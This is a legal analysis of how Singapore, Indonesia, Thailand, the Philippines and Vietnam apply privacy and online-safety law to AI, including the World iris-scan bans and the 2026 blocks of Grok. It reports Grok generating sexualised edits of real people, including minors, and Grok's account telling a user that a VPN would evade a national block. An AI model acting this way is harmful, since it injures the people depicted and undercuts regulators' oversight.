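
The National Privacy Commission's *Guidelines on the Application of Republic Act No. 10173* (2024) apply the Philippine Data Privacy Act to AI. Controllers must choose their legal basis before training starts and explain to people the purpose of the processing, its risks and the expected output. They must also exclude by default any personal data that is "unlikely to improve" the system. This rule could keep customers' religions out of a program that predicts deliveries. It restrains the developer of a general language model much less, because almost any well-written text might improve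 the model slightly.

Singapore treats data that customers provide more strictly than data from the open web. A company that wants to train on customer data must obtain consent through an "AI-specific notification", unless an exception applies, such as those for business improvement and research. The notification explains which data the company will use, how it will use the data, and how customers can refuse. A general notice that data may be used for "new product development" is insufficient for large-scale training (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Many companies wrote their privacy notices in such general terms, so they may have years of customer records that they cannot use for training without asking customers again.

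Vietnam relies most heavily on consent. Its law has exceptions, for example for emergencies and for performing a contract, but no broad ground of legitimate interests. The National Assembly amended the intellectual property law to permit training on published texts, but that permission covers the rights of authors and other owners and doesn't replace the consent of the people the texts describe. A Vietnamese developer could therefore be protected from a newspaper's copyright claim and still face a complaint from someone named in its crime reports.

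Thailand's Personal Data Protection Committee released draft guidelines on AI on 17 February 2026 and gave the public until 25 February to comment, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Seeks Feedback on Draft Data Protection Guidelines for AI* (2026). The draft deals mainly with who is responsible. If a Bangkok clinic pastes patients' notes into a chatbot to get summaries, the clinic is the controller because it decides the purpose and chooses the input, and the chatbot company is normally a processor. If the company then uses the notes to fine-tune its own model, it may become a controller too, as Tilleke & Gibbins explain, and would need its own legal basis.

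Singapore's guidelines similarly give the deployer primary responsibility for choosing a system that meets its legal obligations, and encourage model providers to share information about their safeguards. The earlier guidelines of March 2024, on AI systems that make recommendations and decisions, took the same approach. According to the National Law Review, they advise suppliers to record where training data came from and how it changed during preparation. A hospital or bank can do little to check a foreign model without such records, but suppliers may decline to provide them because the guidelines only encourage them to help.

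### Decisions that software makes about people

An *automated decision* is one that a computer system makes about a person with little or no human judgment. For example, a ride-hailing company's software might flag a driver in Surabaya as faking trips and suspend his account, immediately cutting off his income.

Indonesia's law gives people the right to object to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The provision does not mention AI, but Drew & Napier's guide argues that it covers AI because it does not limit the methods of automated decision-making. The word "solely" weakens the right, because a company could have an employee click to approve each automated decision, such as a suspension, and argue that a person made it. The law leaves the procedure for objections to a government regulation.

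In the Philippines, the driver's statutory right is mainly to be informed about automated processes when decisions that significantly affect him are based solely on them. Under the privacy commission's AI advisory, companies must also let people contest automated decisions that pose a significant risk to their rights, and must provide "meaningful human intervention" by someone with the competence and authority to intervene. An employee who approves every suspension and has no power to reverse one would not meet this requirement. But the advisory is the commission's interpretation of general rights in the act, and a company could challenge it in court.

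The statutes of Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam contain no separate right against automated decisions. A driver in Singapore could ask a company for the data it holds about him and have errors corrected, which would help if its software had confused him with someone else. Correction would not help if the data were accurate but the software had drawn a bad conclusion from them. In Thailand and Vietnam, he could try using a general right to object to the processing of his data, which would at least force the company to consider his case.

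### Assessments, fines and reach abroad

In an impact assessment, an organisation describes what it plans to do with personal data, the risks to the people concerned and how it will reduce them. Indonesia requires one for high-risk processing, which includes automated decisions with legal or other significant effects. The Philippine commission expects one from anyone who scrapes personal data, covering among other things the risk of combining the scraped data with other datasets. Vietnam goes furthest by requiring organisations to file their assessments with the Ministry of Public Security. It gives small companies and start-ups a five-year grace period, with exceptions such as those that process sensitive data directly.

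| Country | Main legal basis for training | Right concerning automated decisions | Impact assessment | Highest administrative fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Consent after a specific notice, or an exception such as public availability | None specific | Required for some exceptions to consent | S$1 million, or 10% of turnover in Singapore for larger companies, if that is more |
| Indonesia | Consent, legitimate interests or another listed ground | To object | Required for high-risk processing | 2% of annual revenue |
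| Thailand | Consent, legitimate interests or another listed ground | None specific | No express duty in the act | 5 million baht per violation |
| Philippines | Consent, legitimate interests or another listed ground | To information; guidance adds a way to contest | Required by the commission | 5 million pesos per act |
| Vietnam | Consent, with narrow exceptions | None specific | Required, and filed with the ministry | 5% of the previous year's revenue for unlawful transfers abroad; 3 billion dong for most other violations |

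Vietnam can also fine people who trade in personal data up to ten times what they earned from it. The maximum fines in Thailand (five million baht, about US$150,000) and the Philippines (five million pesos, less than US$100,000) are small by comparison, and negligible for a large AI company. Both countries' acts also provide for imprisonment, though that threatens a local manager more than a company overseas.

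Data-protection law applies abroad more readily than copyright law. Thailand's act covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Thailand or monitor their behaviour there. Indonesia's covers acts abroad that have legal consequences in Indonesia, and the Philippine and Vietnamese laws can also apply to their people's data overseas. Singapore's applies to organisations wherever they were formed, but requires a link to activity in Singapore. A developer that moves its crawler to another country may therefore escape an Indonesian newspaper's copyright claim but still face data-protection claims from the people in the articles. However, fines are hard to collect from a company with no local office or assets.

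### World's iris scans in three countries

The best evidence of how authorities use these powers comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a project run by Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. World scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb, gives them a digital identity to prove that they are human and unique, and has paid many of them in cryptocurrency. It is connected with AI because its purpose is to tell people from bots. As far as its operator has disclosed, it trained no AI model on the data in question.

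Indonesia acted first. On 4 May 2025, the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced that it had suspended World's registration as an electronic system operator after public reports of suspicious activity, according to Infobanknews (2025). The ministry said that one local company, PT Terang Bulan Abadi, was not registered and that the service was using the registration of another company, PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara. It also found that World had collected eye data from more than 500,000 people in Indonesia since 2021, according to VOI's *Already Operating Since 2021, World Pockets 500 Thousand Data Cuts*.

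The ministry then investigated suspected breaches of data-protection law. On 16 June it kept the suspension in place, citing risks to vulnerable groups among other reasons (Investortrust's *Sanctions Remain, Indonesia Blocks World App Over Ongoing Privacy Breaches*, 2025). It told the company to stop scanning Indonesians and to delete the iris data stored on users' devices (VOI's *Komdigi Still Closes World Access*). The ministry's concern was privacy, but it stopped the business using the rules on electronic systems. Those rules worked within days once the ministry used them, but they had not protected the people scanned in the previous four years.

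On 23 September 2025, the Philippine National Privacy Commission used the Data Privacy Act to order World to stop scanning irises in the country. BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* reports that the commission concluded people had not consented freely, because the cryptocurrency World offered put "undue financial pressure" on them. The commission also found that their consent was not informed, because they received a technical 29-page privacy notice immediately before the scan. World said that its scanner, the Orb, deleted images within seconds, but it gave the commission no technical proof, and one of its consent forms mentioned keeping image data for up to ten years. Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by Global Identity Platform* adds that the commission found no mechanism to ensure deletion when someone withdrew consent.

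The order took effect at once and required the company to stop scanning, remove its app from Philippine app stores and stop transferring the data it already had. Tools for Humanity said it had completed a year-long compliance process and would ask the commission to reconsider (Daily Tribune, 2025). Its local operator called the order a reversal that followed a change in the commission's leadership.

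The commission's argument that iris scans were excessive is weaker than its others. It held that less intrusive methods were available, and suggested that a person's physical presence at registration could show that she was not a bot. That would prove she was human, but it would not stop her from registering again under another name, which the scan is meant to prevent. The findings on payment, notice and deletion do not depend on this argument.

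Thailand's Personal Data Protection Committee noted risks in World's iris-scanning project on 17 May 2025 and ordered a halt on 24 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Committee ordered suspension and deletion of iris-scan records*. Unlike the Indonesian ministry, it acted under the data-protection statute. The order also required World to delete 1.2 million people's scans. The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme* (2025) gives unlawful consent and security risks as the grounds. World's Thai operation paused scanning but planned to challenge the decision in court, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*.

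The Thai case then became a criminal investigation. On 8 January 2026, officers searched five places in Bangkok and seized documents and four scanning devices, which they planned to examine for Thai citizens' iris data (Department of Special Investigation's *DSI launches operation to search 5 locations* (2026)). They also wanted to find out where the data had gone. The authorities therefore did not know, more than six weeks after the deletion order, whether the scans still existed or who had them.

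The possible offence was under section 14 of the Computer-Related Crime Act. Investigators also looked into irregularities in how the project distributed cryptocurrency, and into an agreement between the digital ministry and a foreign investment fund linked to the companies involved. At a press conference on 30 January, officials said that most participants had come for the cryptocurrency and either misunderstood or did not know what consent involved, according to the Department of Special Investigation's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026).

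All three authorities stopped a foreign technology company from operating, and none of the published accounts mentions a fine. The ban itself was a serious penalty for World, which builds its identity network by scanning people in person. The cases are much less informative about AI models because they depended on whether people had validly consented to the collection of biometric data. WalasTech's *National Privacy Commission orders World App to stop operations in the Philippines* reported that the company told the commission it did not use that data for AI training. A chatbot developer scraping the web from California would also have no local devices for regulators to seize or participants for them to interview.

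### Erasing data from a trained model

The Indonesian, Thai, Philippine and Vietnamese laws let people demand the deletion of their data in certain circumstances. Thailand's act allows a controller to anonymise the data instead, and detailed criteria for doing so took effect on 11 November 2024, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Criteria for Deletion, Destruction, and De-identification of Personal Data* (2024). Singapore has no general right to erasure, but people there can withdraw consent and have errors corrected, and organisations must stop keeping personal data they no longer need.

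These rules suit databases better than trained models. Suppose a teacher in Cebu finds that a chatbot gives out her home address. If the chatbot looks up answers in a document store (retrieval-augmented generation), an engineer can remove its source by deleting the document. Deleting the page from the developer's training files, however, does not change a model that has already been trained. If the model has memorised the address, the information is spread across a great many parameters that also help it do other things, so the developer cannot delete it like a database record.

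The cleanest solution is to retrain the model without her page. For a large model this can cost many millions of dollars, and the developer would have to do it again for the next request. Researchers have tried to reduce the cost by splitting the training data and training a separate small model on each part, so that a deletion affects only one of them. This works reasonably well for simple classifiers, but it is hard to build a good general language model that way.

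Another approach, *machine unlearning*, adjusts the finished model so that it no longer produces the address. This takes far less computation than retraining but is less certain to work, because researchers have recovered information it was meant to remove by rephrasing a question or training the model a little more. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. The teacher would probably be satisfied if the filter worked, though the model would still contain her address. If the model's weights can be downloaded, a filter on the developer's own service does not affect copies that other people run.

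Regulators have so far accepted partial remedies. The Philippine advisory lets a company explain that it can't fully carry out a request, but the company must then achieve the intended effect "as far as possible" by other means. A company that never built a way to handle requests cannot argue that the requests are unreasonable. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, Singapore's guidelines on correcting data encourage organisations to remove inaccurate personal data from their datasets before the next training run and to consider output filters in the meantime.

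This is a fair compromise for a developer who collected the data lawfully and has one unhappy teacher. It is less convincing where the collection was unlawful from the start, because the developer could rely on the cost of retraining to keep the model anyway. In a harsher US precedent from 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete both users' photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with them. The authorities in the five countries might be able to justify a similar order under their broad powers to stop unlawful processing, but the World orders did not test this.

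World's case is a smaller version of the same problem. The company turns each iris image into a numerical code, and Indonesia's ministry questioned it about both the images and the codes. Deleting an image doesn't delete the code computed from it. Thai investigators needed a search warrant and forensic specialists to look for 1.2 million ordinary records, and checking that a model no longer contains one person's address will be harder.

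### Indonesia's missing agency

Indonesia's data-protection law empowers an agency, which the president must establish, to impose administrative sanctions. Companies had until October 2024 to comply with the law. The regulation to create the agency was still a draft in February 2026, and there has been no clear public sign since then that the agency has opened.

Until the agency opens, nobody can impose the fine of 2 percent of revenue. The driver in Surabaya can object to the ride-hailing company, but if the company ignores him, he has no specialised authority to turn to. Nobody routinely reviews impact assessments or publishes detailed guidance on training, as the regulators in Singapore and Manila have done. He can still sue, and the police can pursue the law's criminal offences, but both are slow and expensive ways to resolve a dispute over one account.

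The communications ministry fills part of the gap with its power over registrations, as it did with World. This works best against services the country can easily do without. If an e-wallet with tens of millions of users trained a model on their payment records without permission, suspending its registration would hurt the users more than the violation had. A fine or an order to stop using the model would be a better remedy.

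Enforcement would take time even after the regulation was signed. Thailand's act has been fully in force since June 2022, but its committee did not issue its first large fine until August 2024. A new Indonesian agency would have to hire staff and set up procedures before it could handle a complaint as technical as one about a phone number memorised by a model.

### Powers that regulators have actually used

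Most enforcement has concerned careless handling of data. Singapore's largest penalties came in January 2019, after hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients. The commission fined SingHealth, a public healthcare group, S$250,000 and its technology provider S$750,000. In August 2024, Thailand fined a retailer 7 million baht after its customers' data leaked to telephone scammers. The fine exceeded the 5-million-baht maximum because the retailer had committed several violations. A year later, the Thai committee announced that it had fined a private hospital 1.21 million baht after patients' records were found being used as snack wrappers.

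None of these cases depended on a theory of how AI works. The Thai regulator had recorded 2,672 complaints by January 2026, and the most common problems were collecting too much data and collecting or sharing it without a legal basis (Kosada Law, 2026). An AI developer could easily do any of these things, and the committee would not need new powers to act against one that did. Its chair, Thienchai Na Nakorn, has urged companies not to wait for an AI statute because the existing act is already enforceable against AI systems that process personal data (Galvez, 2026, *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance*). He also said that final guidance on AI would follow later in 2026.

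Descriptions of enforcement can make regulators look more active on AI than they have been. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) says the Philippine commission has taken enforcement action on AI, but its examples are the commission's AI advisory, its guidelines on consent and a circular that makes organisations register their data-processing systems and notify the commission of automated decisions. These tell companies what to do, and the register could help the commission choose whom to inspect, but none of them is a case against anyone.

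The difficult questions remain open until a regulator or court applies the law to a particular model. A developer may accept that it needs a legal basis and still argue that its legitimate interests are sufficient, or that the model's parameters contain no personal data.

### Harms that involve no personal data

Data-protection law gives people little or no basis for complaint about AI advice or decisions that do not depend on personal data. For example, a chatbot might tell an anonymous user to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when combined, or an insurer might use AI to raise prices across a district based on flood statistics that identify nobody.

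The same is true of some of the worst harms a capable model could cause. A model trained on no personal data might find a flaw in a port's operating software and help an attacker stop the cranes. An impact assessment would probably miss this because it covers risks to the people whose data the developer uses, and the dock workers are not among them.

If the attacker also copied the port's employee records, the port would have to deal with a data breach and perhaps notify the regulator. The port would have this duty, rather than the model's developer, because it held the records. To punish the attack on the cranes, prosecutors would need a law that protects computer systems whether or not they hold personal data.

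## Electronic-information and online-safety law: deepfakes, fraud and blocked services

All five countries punish people who break into or disable other people's computer systems. In Indonesia, getting past a system's security carries up to eight years in prison. These offences are written for human intruders, so they are hard to apply to attacks that AI agents carry out on their own. Laws on electronic systems also govern what people put online, and authorities acting against AI have mostly used these content rules.

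Suppose an office worker in Bandung uses an image generator to turn a colleague's photo into a fake nude, then posts it on a social network. Police can prosecute him, which may deter others but leaves the picture online. The communications ministry can order the network to remove the picture, which helps his colleague but does not stop him from making another. A government can also press the developer to make the generator refuse such requests, which protects people who have not yet been targeted. Legislators wrote most of these laws for users and platforms, so governments have had to improvise to reach developers.

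### Indonesia's electronic agent and its operator

Under Article 21 of Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008, the operator of an electronic agent (software that acts by itself) bears the legal consequences of transactions made through it. An airline cannot avoid responsibility simply by blaming its booking chatbot for selling a ticket at a tenth of the normal price. The operator is responsible even if the agent failed because an outsider tampered with the system, but customers bear losses caused by their own negligence.

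The rule suits sales but little else, because neither a fake nude nor a chatbot's false claim that a teacher has a criminal record is a transaction. Victims in such cases would have to rely on general law or on Article 15, which makes operators responsible for running their systems reliably and securely. Gunadi notes that Indonesian law does not treat AI as a legal subject, so only the people and businesses that unlawfully design, deploy or use it can be liable. No Indonesian court has yet ruled on how to divide liability among them.

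Gunadi's doubt about whether adaptive AI fits the definition of an electronic agent matters less for content than for contracts, because a company can be an electronic system operator whether or not its model counts as an agent. The Indonesian government's definition of an operator covers those who run a system alone or jointly, so a chatbot's developer and the social network that hosts it could both be operators. A laboratory that only releases a model for download fits the definition less easily, because it may run nothing for Indonesian users.

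The Government of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2024* (2024), or Law No. 1 of 2024, gave the government more power over operators. Article 40 lets it cut off access to unlawful content or order an operator to do so. It can also order operators to moderate content that endangers life or health, which could include a chatbot's instructions for self-harm. Article 16A requires operators to protect children from the development stage onwards, for example by verifying users' ages and providing a way to report abuse.

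Article 40A comes closest to giving the government power over the model itself. The government may order an operator to adjust its electronic system or take "certain actions", and can respond to a refusal with a warning, a fine, a suspension or a block. On this wording, the government could order a chatbot company to add a filter or retrain its model. The stated purpose is a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem, and it is hard to think of an order that such a broad purpose would rule out. The article leaves the details to a government regulation.

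Foreign companies' terms of service often specify the law of California or Ireland, which is a common obstacle to claims against them. The same amendment addresses this in Article 18A, which applies Indonesian law to an operator's standard terms if the user is from Indonesia and agreed to them there. The article determines which law governs the contract, but it doesn't make a foreign company appear in court or pay.

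### Registration and the power to block

Ministerial Regulation No. 5 of 2020 requires private operators to register with the ministry, including foreign ones that serve Indonesian users. This gives officials a company to contact and a registration they can suspend, as they did with World's operators in 2025. In July 2022 the ministry blocked Steam, Yahoo and PayPal, among others, for missing the registration deadline. It temporarily reopened PayPal after people complained that they could not access their money.

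The ministry blocks a service by having internet providers stop connecting customers to it. This requires neither the service's cooperation nor a court order. The method is crude, because a provider can easily block a website or an app's servers but cannot tell one chatbot request from another.

Article 9 of the regulation provides grounds for blocking companies even if they have registered. *Mengapa Pemerintah RI Menilai Grok Elon Musk Bermasalah?* (Mediana, 2026), a report for the newspaper Kompas, summarises the article as requiring operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited information. The word "facilitate" is useful for regulating AI because an image generator contains no nude picture of the woman in Bandung until someone asks for one. A regulator can plausibly argue that the generator facilitates such pictures if it produces them on request.

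### The offences that moved in 2026

Indonesia's new Criminal Code took effect on 2 January 2026. Law No. 1 of 2026 (Government of Indonesia, *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2026 tentang Penyesuaian Pidana*, 2026) adjusted the Code on the same day. The Code's revised repeal clause removes several offences from the Electronic Information and Transactions Law and replaces references to them with references to articles of the Code. The ministry's powers over operators did not change.

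The move makes the law on sexual deepfakes harsher but leaves a gap. Under the old Article 27, people who distributed indecent content or made it accessible to the public faced up to six years in prison. Article 407 of the Code also covers making and providing pornography, and it raises the maximum to ten years. However, its official explanation excludes pornography that people make for themselves. The man in Bandung commits the offence if he posts the picture, but perhaps not if he keeps it on his phone, even though his colleague never agreed to it.

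A prosecutor could try to argue that a company makes or provides pornography when its generator produces it on demand. Corporations can commit offences under the Code, and the maximum fine for this one would normally be 5 billion rupiah, about US$300,000. But the Code generally requires intent, and a company that had banned such pictures in its terms of use would deny that it intended to produce them. The user is much easier to convict. Mediana describes a student in Semarang who used AI to make pornographic images from photos of teachers, pupils and alumni of his old school and posted them on social media.

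The repeal left in force Article 35 of the older law, which punishes manipulating electronic information to make it seem authentic with up to 12 years in prison. Parliament wrote the article long before deepfakes, but its wording fits them well. Police relied on it in January 2025 when they arrested a man in Lampung over fake videos in which President Prabowo Subianto appeared to offer people financial aid. Victims paid an "administration fee" and received nothing. Since 2024, investigators of such scams have also been able to temporarily freeze bank accounts, electronic money and digital assets, which gives victims a better chance of recovering some of their money than a conviction a year later.

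The drafting is less clear for defamation. Law No. 1 of 2026 repeals Article 27(3), the old defamation offence, but the 2024 amendment had already moved defamation to a new Article 27A, which the repeal clause does not list. Read literally, Article 27A remains in force alongside the Code's own defamation offences. Someone who posts a deepfake of a shopkeeper taking a bribe could therefore fall under both, and lawyers will have to argue about which applies.

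### Grok in Indonesia

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available through a separate app and through Elon Musk's social network X. Around the start of 2026, large numbers of people on X began asking it to undress women in photographs, and it often posted the results in public replies. Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to get Grok to edit photos to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January, according to Mediana. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that users of a dark-web forum had used Grok to make sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13.

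On 7 January Alexander Sabar, the Indonesian ministry's director general for supervising the digital space, said that Grok had no specific safeguards against making pornography from people's private photos. The next day, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which made users easier to trace but did not remove the tools. Two days later Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, as Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) reported.

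The ministry based its order suspending Grok on Article 9 of the 2020 ministerial regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). The minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Fortune, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). The ministry also summoned X to explain itself. It could suspend Grok without showing that xAI had committed a crime or identifying any particular user or picture.

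Wahyudi Djafar, a policy specialist at Raksha Initiatives, told Mediana that the hardest problem was deciding whether Grok, X or the person who typed the prompt was responsible under Indonesian law. The ministry avoided this question by dealing with X Corp, which had registered as an operator and could speak for the service. It helped that Musk controlled both X and xAI, since the developer of an independent app could not have answered for a foreign laboratory whose model it licensed.

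*Indonesia takes hard line against Elon Musk over deepfakes* (Tanamal, 2026) reports that by 14 January X had assured the ministry that Grok would not be used for pornography and that it would act against accounts that misused it. The ministry kept the block in place until 1 February, when it announced that it was restoring access on conditions, after X Corp sent a letter with what Sabar described as concrete plans. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* lists the commitments: stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents.

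Sabar said the ministry would keep checking that these measures worked and would block Grok again if it found violations. The threat is credible because the ministry had just blocked Grok. But the published commitments are too general for an outsider to test. They set no limit, for instance, on how often Grok may fail when someone tries to trick it into undressing a real person in an image.

### Five days in the Philippines

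The Philippine government announced its own ban on Grok on 15 January, according to Trajano's commentary *Grok* (2026). Most reports date the block itself to 16 January. The Department of Information and Communications Technology issued the order under the Cybercrime Prevention Act, with help from the telecommunications regulator and the government's cybercrime centre (Technobaboy, *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines*, 2026). The regulator blocked Grok within 24 hours of the request, according to Mitra's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* (2026).

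The Cybercrime Prevention Act is a weaker basis for this than it seems. Section 19 let the Department of Justice block data that appeared to break the act, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2014 in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* because it allowed officials to restrict speech without a court order. A 2022 law against the online sexual exploitation of children is a firmer basis. It covers computer-generated images of children and requires internet companies to act against such material when the authorities notify them.

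This may help explain why officials stressed the danger to children. Philippine law protects adult women less clearly, because the 2009 act against photo and video voyeurism covers only recording or sharing real intimate images, not fake ones. A prosecutor could try the cybercrime act's identity theft offence or the 2019 law on gender-based harassment, but would have to argue that they apply. No court had to decide whether the ban was lawful.

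The department's secretary, Henry Aguda, described the bargain as "if you protect the Philippines, we'll unblock that". He added that xAI could then use the Philippines as a reference in other countries, according to Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*. The department lifted the ban on 21 January after a technical assessment by several agencies (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026)).

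Officials' accounts of what xAI had agreed to do don't quite match. Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes the cybercrime centre as saying that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", which sounds like the end of image editing. GizGuide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) describes a milder commitment to stricter content moderation and tighter limits on prompts about real people. A user in Manila could still brighten a holiday photo with Grok under the second description, but not the first.

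The department said it had checked the safeguards and would monitor xAI's "self-policing" (Daily Tribune, *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes*, 2026). Five days is enough to try a few hundred prompts, but probably too short to find the less obvious ways around a filter, which users often discover over weeks.

### How much the blocks changed

On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing images of real people, according to *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), a news story carried by LexisNexis. X also said it would use location to block images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. A country's content law can therefore directly change what its users can generate with an AI service.

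Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, but the Philippines had not. California's attorney general had also opened an investigation, and British and European regulators were putting pressure on X. The Indonesian block may have sped up the change, but the timing doesn't show how much it contributed. The Southeast Asian governments did get written promises from the company and replies to their letters.

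The published accounts describe measures applied outside the model. xAI can refuse certain prompts, check pictures before showing them, or switch off a feature in one country. These measures are quick to install and easy to reverse. None of the accounts mentions retraining the model.

The blocks were also incomplete. Grok remained available inside X for some users in Indonesia and Malaysia, and its account told one Malaysian user that a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, would get around the restriction. Trajano warns that such bans can push harmful content into less regulated places. Blocking still worked on Grok because one well-known company ran it and wanted to keep its users. But someone who wants to make fake nudes can also download an image model and run it at home, which leaves a ministry with no service to block or operator to summon.

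### Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore

Thailand's Computer-Related Crime Act of 2007, amended in 2017, has an offence that fits deepfakes better than almost anything in Indonesian or Philippine law. Section 16 sets a maximum of three years in prison for electronically creating or altering an image of someone and posting it online, if the image is likely to damage that person's reputation or expose them to hatred or shame. Section 14 covers dishonestly spreading false data and making obscene data available to the public.

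To remove content in Thailand, officials normally ask a court for an order under section 20. The court can order the digital ministry or a service provider to stop the content from spreading. This is slower than an Indonesian block, but it requires officials to persuade a judge. Neither the offences nor section 20 clearly allows anyone to order a developer to redesign a model. But section 15 punishes service providers that knowingly cooperate in an offence, so a company that has received many complaints has a reason to change its product.

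Thailand has put more direct pressure on companies to prevent fraud. Since April 2025, an emergency decree on technology crime has made banks, telephone companies and social networks share responsibility for customers' losses if they fail to meet official anti-scam standards. A bank that might have to repay a victim has a strong reason to improve its checks for cloned voices, even though the decree doesn't regulate voice-cloning software.

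Vietnam's revised Cybersecurity Law, which replaced the 2018 act on 1 July 2026, bans the unlawful use of AI to fake a person's video, image or voice. The Ministry of Public Security can demand that platforms take down unlawful content, and the 2018 act already required them to comply within 24 hours. The AI Law separately requires certain AI-generated content to be labelled.

Singapore uses several narrower statutes. Its Penal Code punishes people who distribute intimate images without consent and expressly includes images altered to look intimate. The Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 lets authorities who suspect certain crimes order people and platforms to remove content, restrict accounts or block services. For scams, they may act when they suspect that someone is preparing one.

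That act also contains the clearest power in the five countries to make a company redesign a service to counter fraud. In September 2025, Singapore's police ordered Meta to introduce measures, including better facial recognition, against Facebook accounts and advertisements that impersonated senior officials. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. Scammers often use deepfakes for such impersonation, but the order required nothing of the companies whose models may have produced the advertisements.

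Victims in Singapore can also act for themselves. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, provides for an Online Safety Commission that can order platforms to take down harmful content. It also lets victims sue the people who posted it and, in some cases, the platforms. The act lists 13 kinds of harm, one of which is "inauthentic material abuse", its term for harmful deepfakes. The government chose to start with five others, including intimate image abuse and stalking, so a fake nude would be covered earlier than a fake video of someone shouting racist abuse.

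### Deepfakes during elections

Singapore has the most precise election rule. A 2024 amendment to its election laws bans digitally made online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban applies from the day the authorities formally call the election until polls close. It covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, but not obvious cartoons or ordinary photo touch-ups. The returning officer can order the removal of banned advertising, and a social network that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

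In the Philippines, the Commission on Elections used its existing powers to write rules for the 2025 vote. Candidates had to register their official online accounts and disclose their use of AI in campaign material, and the rules prohibited deepfakes meant to deceive voters. Regulators could adopt these rules in a few months without an act of Congress. But registration does little about the many fakes that come from anonymous accounts with no formal connection to a campaign.

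In January 2025, Indonesia's Constitutional Court interpreted the election law's reference to a candidate's "self-image" to mean that campaign pictures may not be excessively manipulated with AI. The ruling followed a 2024 campaign in which AI portraits made Prabowo, a former general, look like a cuddly cartoon. How much manipulation counts as excessive remains open to dispute. Thailand has no similarly specific statute and would rely on section 14 of its Computer Crime Act and the general ban on deceiving voters about candidates.

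### What each country's law can do

| Country | Punish the user | Remove content or block a service | Make a company change its system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Criminal Code for pornography; Article 35 for manipulated information | The ministry can do both without a court | Article 40A on paper; in Grok's case, a block and negotiation |
| Philippines | Identity theft, fraud and child-abuse offences; less clear for fake nudes of adults | Strongest for child-abuse material; doubtful for other content since 2014 | No clear power; xAI agreed to changes to end the ban |
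| Thailand | Section 16 for damaging images; section 14 for false or obscene data | Normally by court order | No clear power; shared liability encourages changes against scams |
| Vietnam | Ban on unlawful AI fakes of people | The police ministry can order removal | Mostly a matter for the AI Law |
| Singapore | Penal Code for intimate images; an offence for election deepfakes | Several agencies, each for listed harms | Orders to online services to prevent scams |

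### The risk to lawful speech

Critics of these laws object that officials can use the same powers against satire, journalism and political opposition. In May 2025 Indonesian police arrested a student at the Bandung Institute of Technology over a meme, reportedly made with AI, that showed Prabowo kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. They relied on the article on indecent content and on Article 35. Police could use the same articles against someone who made a fake nude or ran a scam. They released the student from custody a few days later, after public criticism.

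Other cases involve no AI but use the same statutes. In 2024 an Indonesian court sentenced Daniel Frits Maurits Tangkilisan, an environmental activist, to seven months in prison for hate speech over a Facebook comment about people who supported shrimp farms. A higher court later acquitted him. In 2020 a Philippine court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of cyber libel over an article that her news site first published before the cybercrime act existed. In May 2025 Vietnam ordered internet providers to block the messaging service Telegram, citing scams, drug dealing and groups that spread anti-government documents.

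Singapore's law against online falsehoods, passed in 2019, lets ministers order people to publish a correction. Several of its earliest targets were opposition politicians and government critics. They could appeal to a court, but only after asking the minister to reconsider, and the correction normally had to stay up in the meantime.

The preamble to Indonesia's 2024 amendment of its electronic-information law acknowledges that several provisions had led to conflicting interpretations and controversy. In its closing statement on the bill, *Pendapat Akhir Presiden Atas Rancangan Undang-Undang*, the government accepted a constitutional duty to guarantee free expression online but insisted that the state must also put protecting the public interest first. The amendment allows only the victim to start a defamation case and exempts statements made in the public interest. It also exempts art and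 science from the offence of distributing indecent content.

Some later changes support the government's reply. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that government bodies, companies and groups cannot be victims of online defamation under Article 27A. The Criminal Code's replacement for the online hate-speech offence applies only if the message leads to violence against people or property, so a Facebook comment like Tangkilisan's would probably no longer qualify. However, the Code's pornography article depends on community standards at the time, which gives a satirist little idea of what it prohibits.

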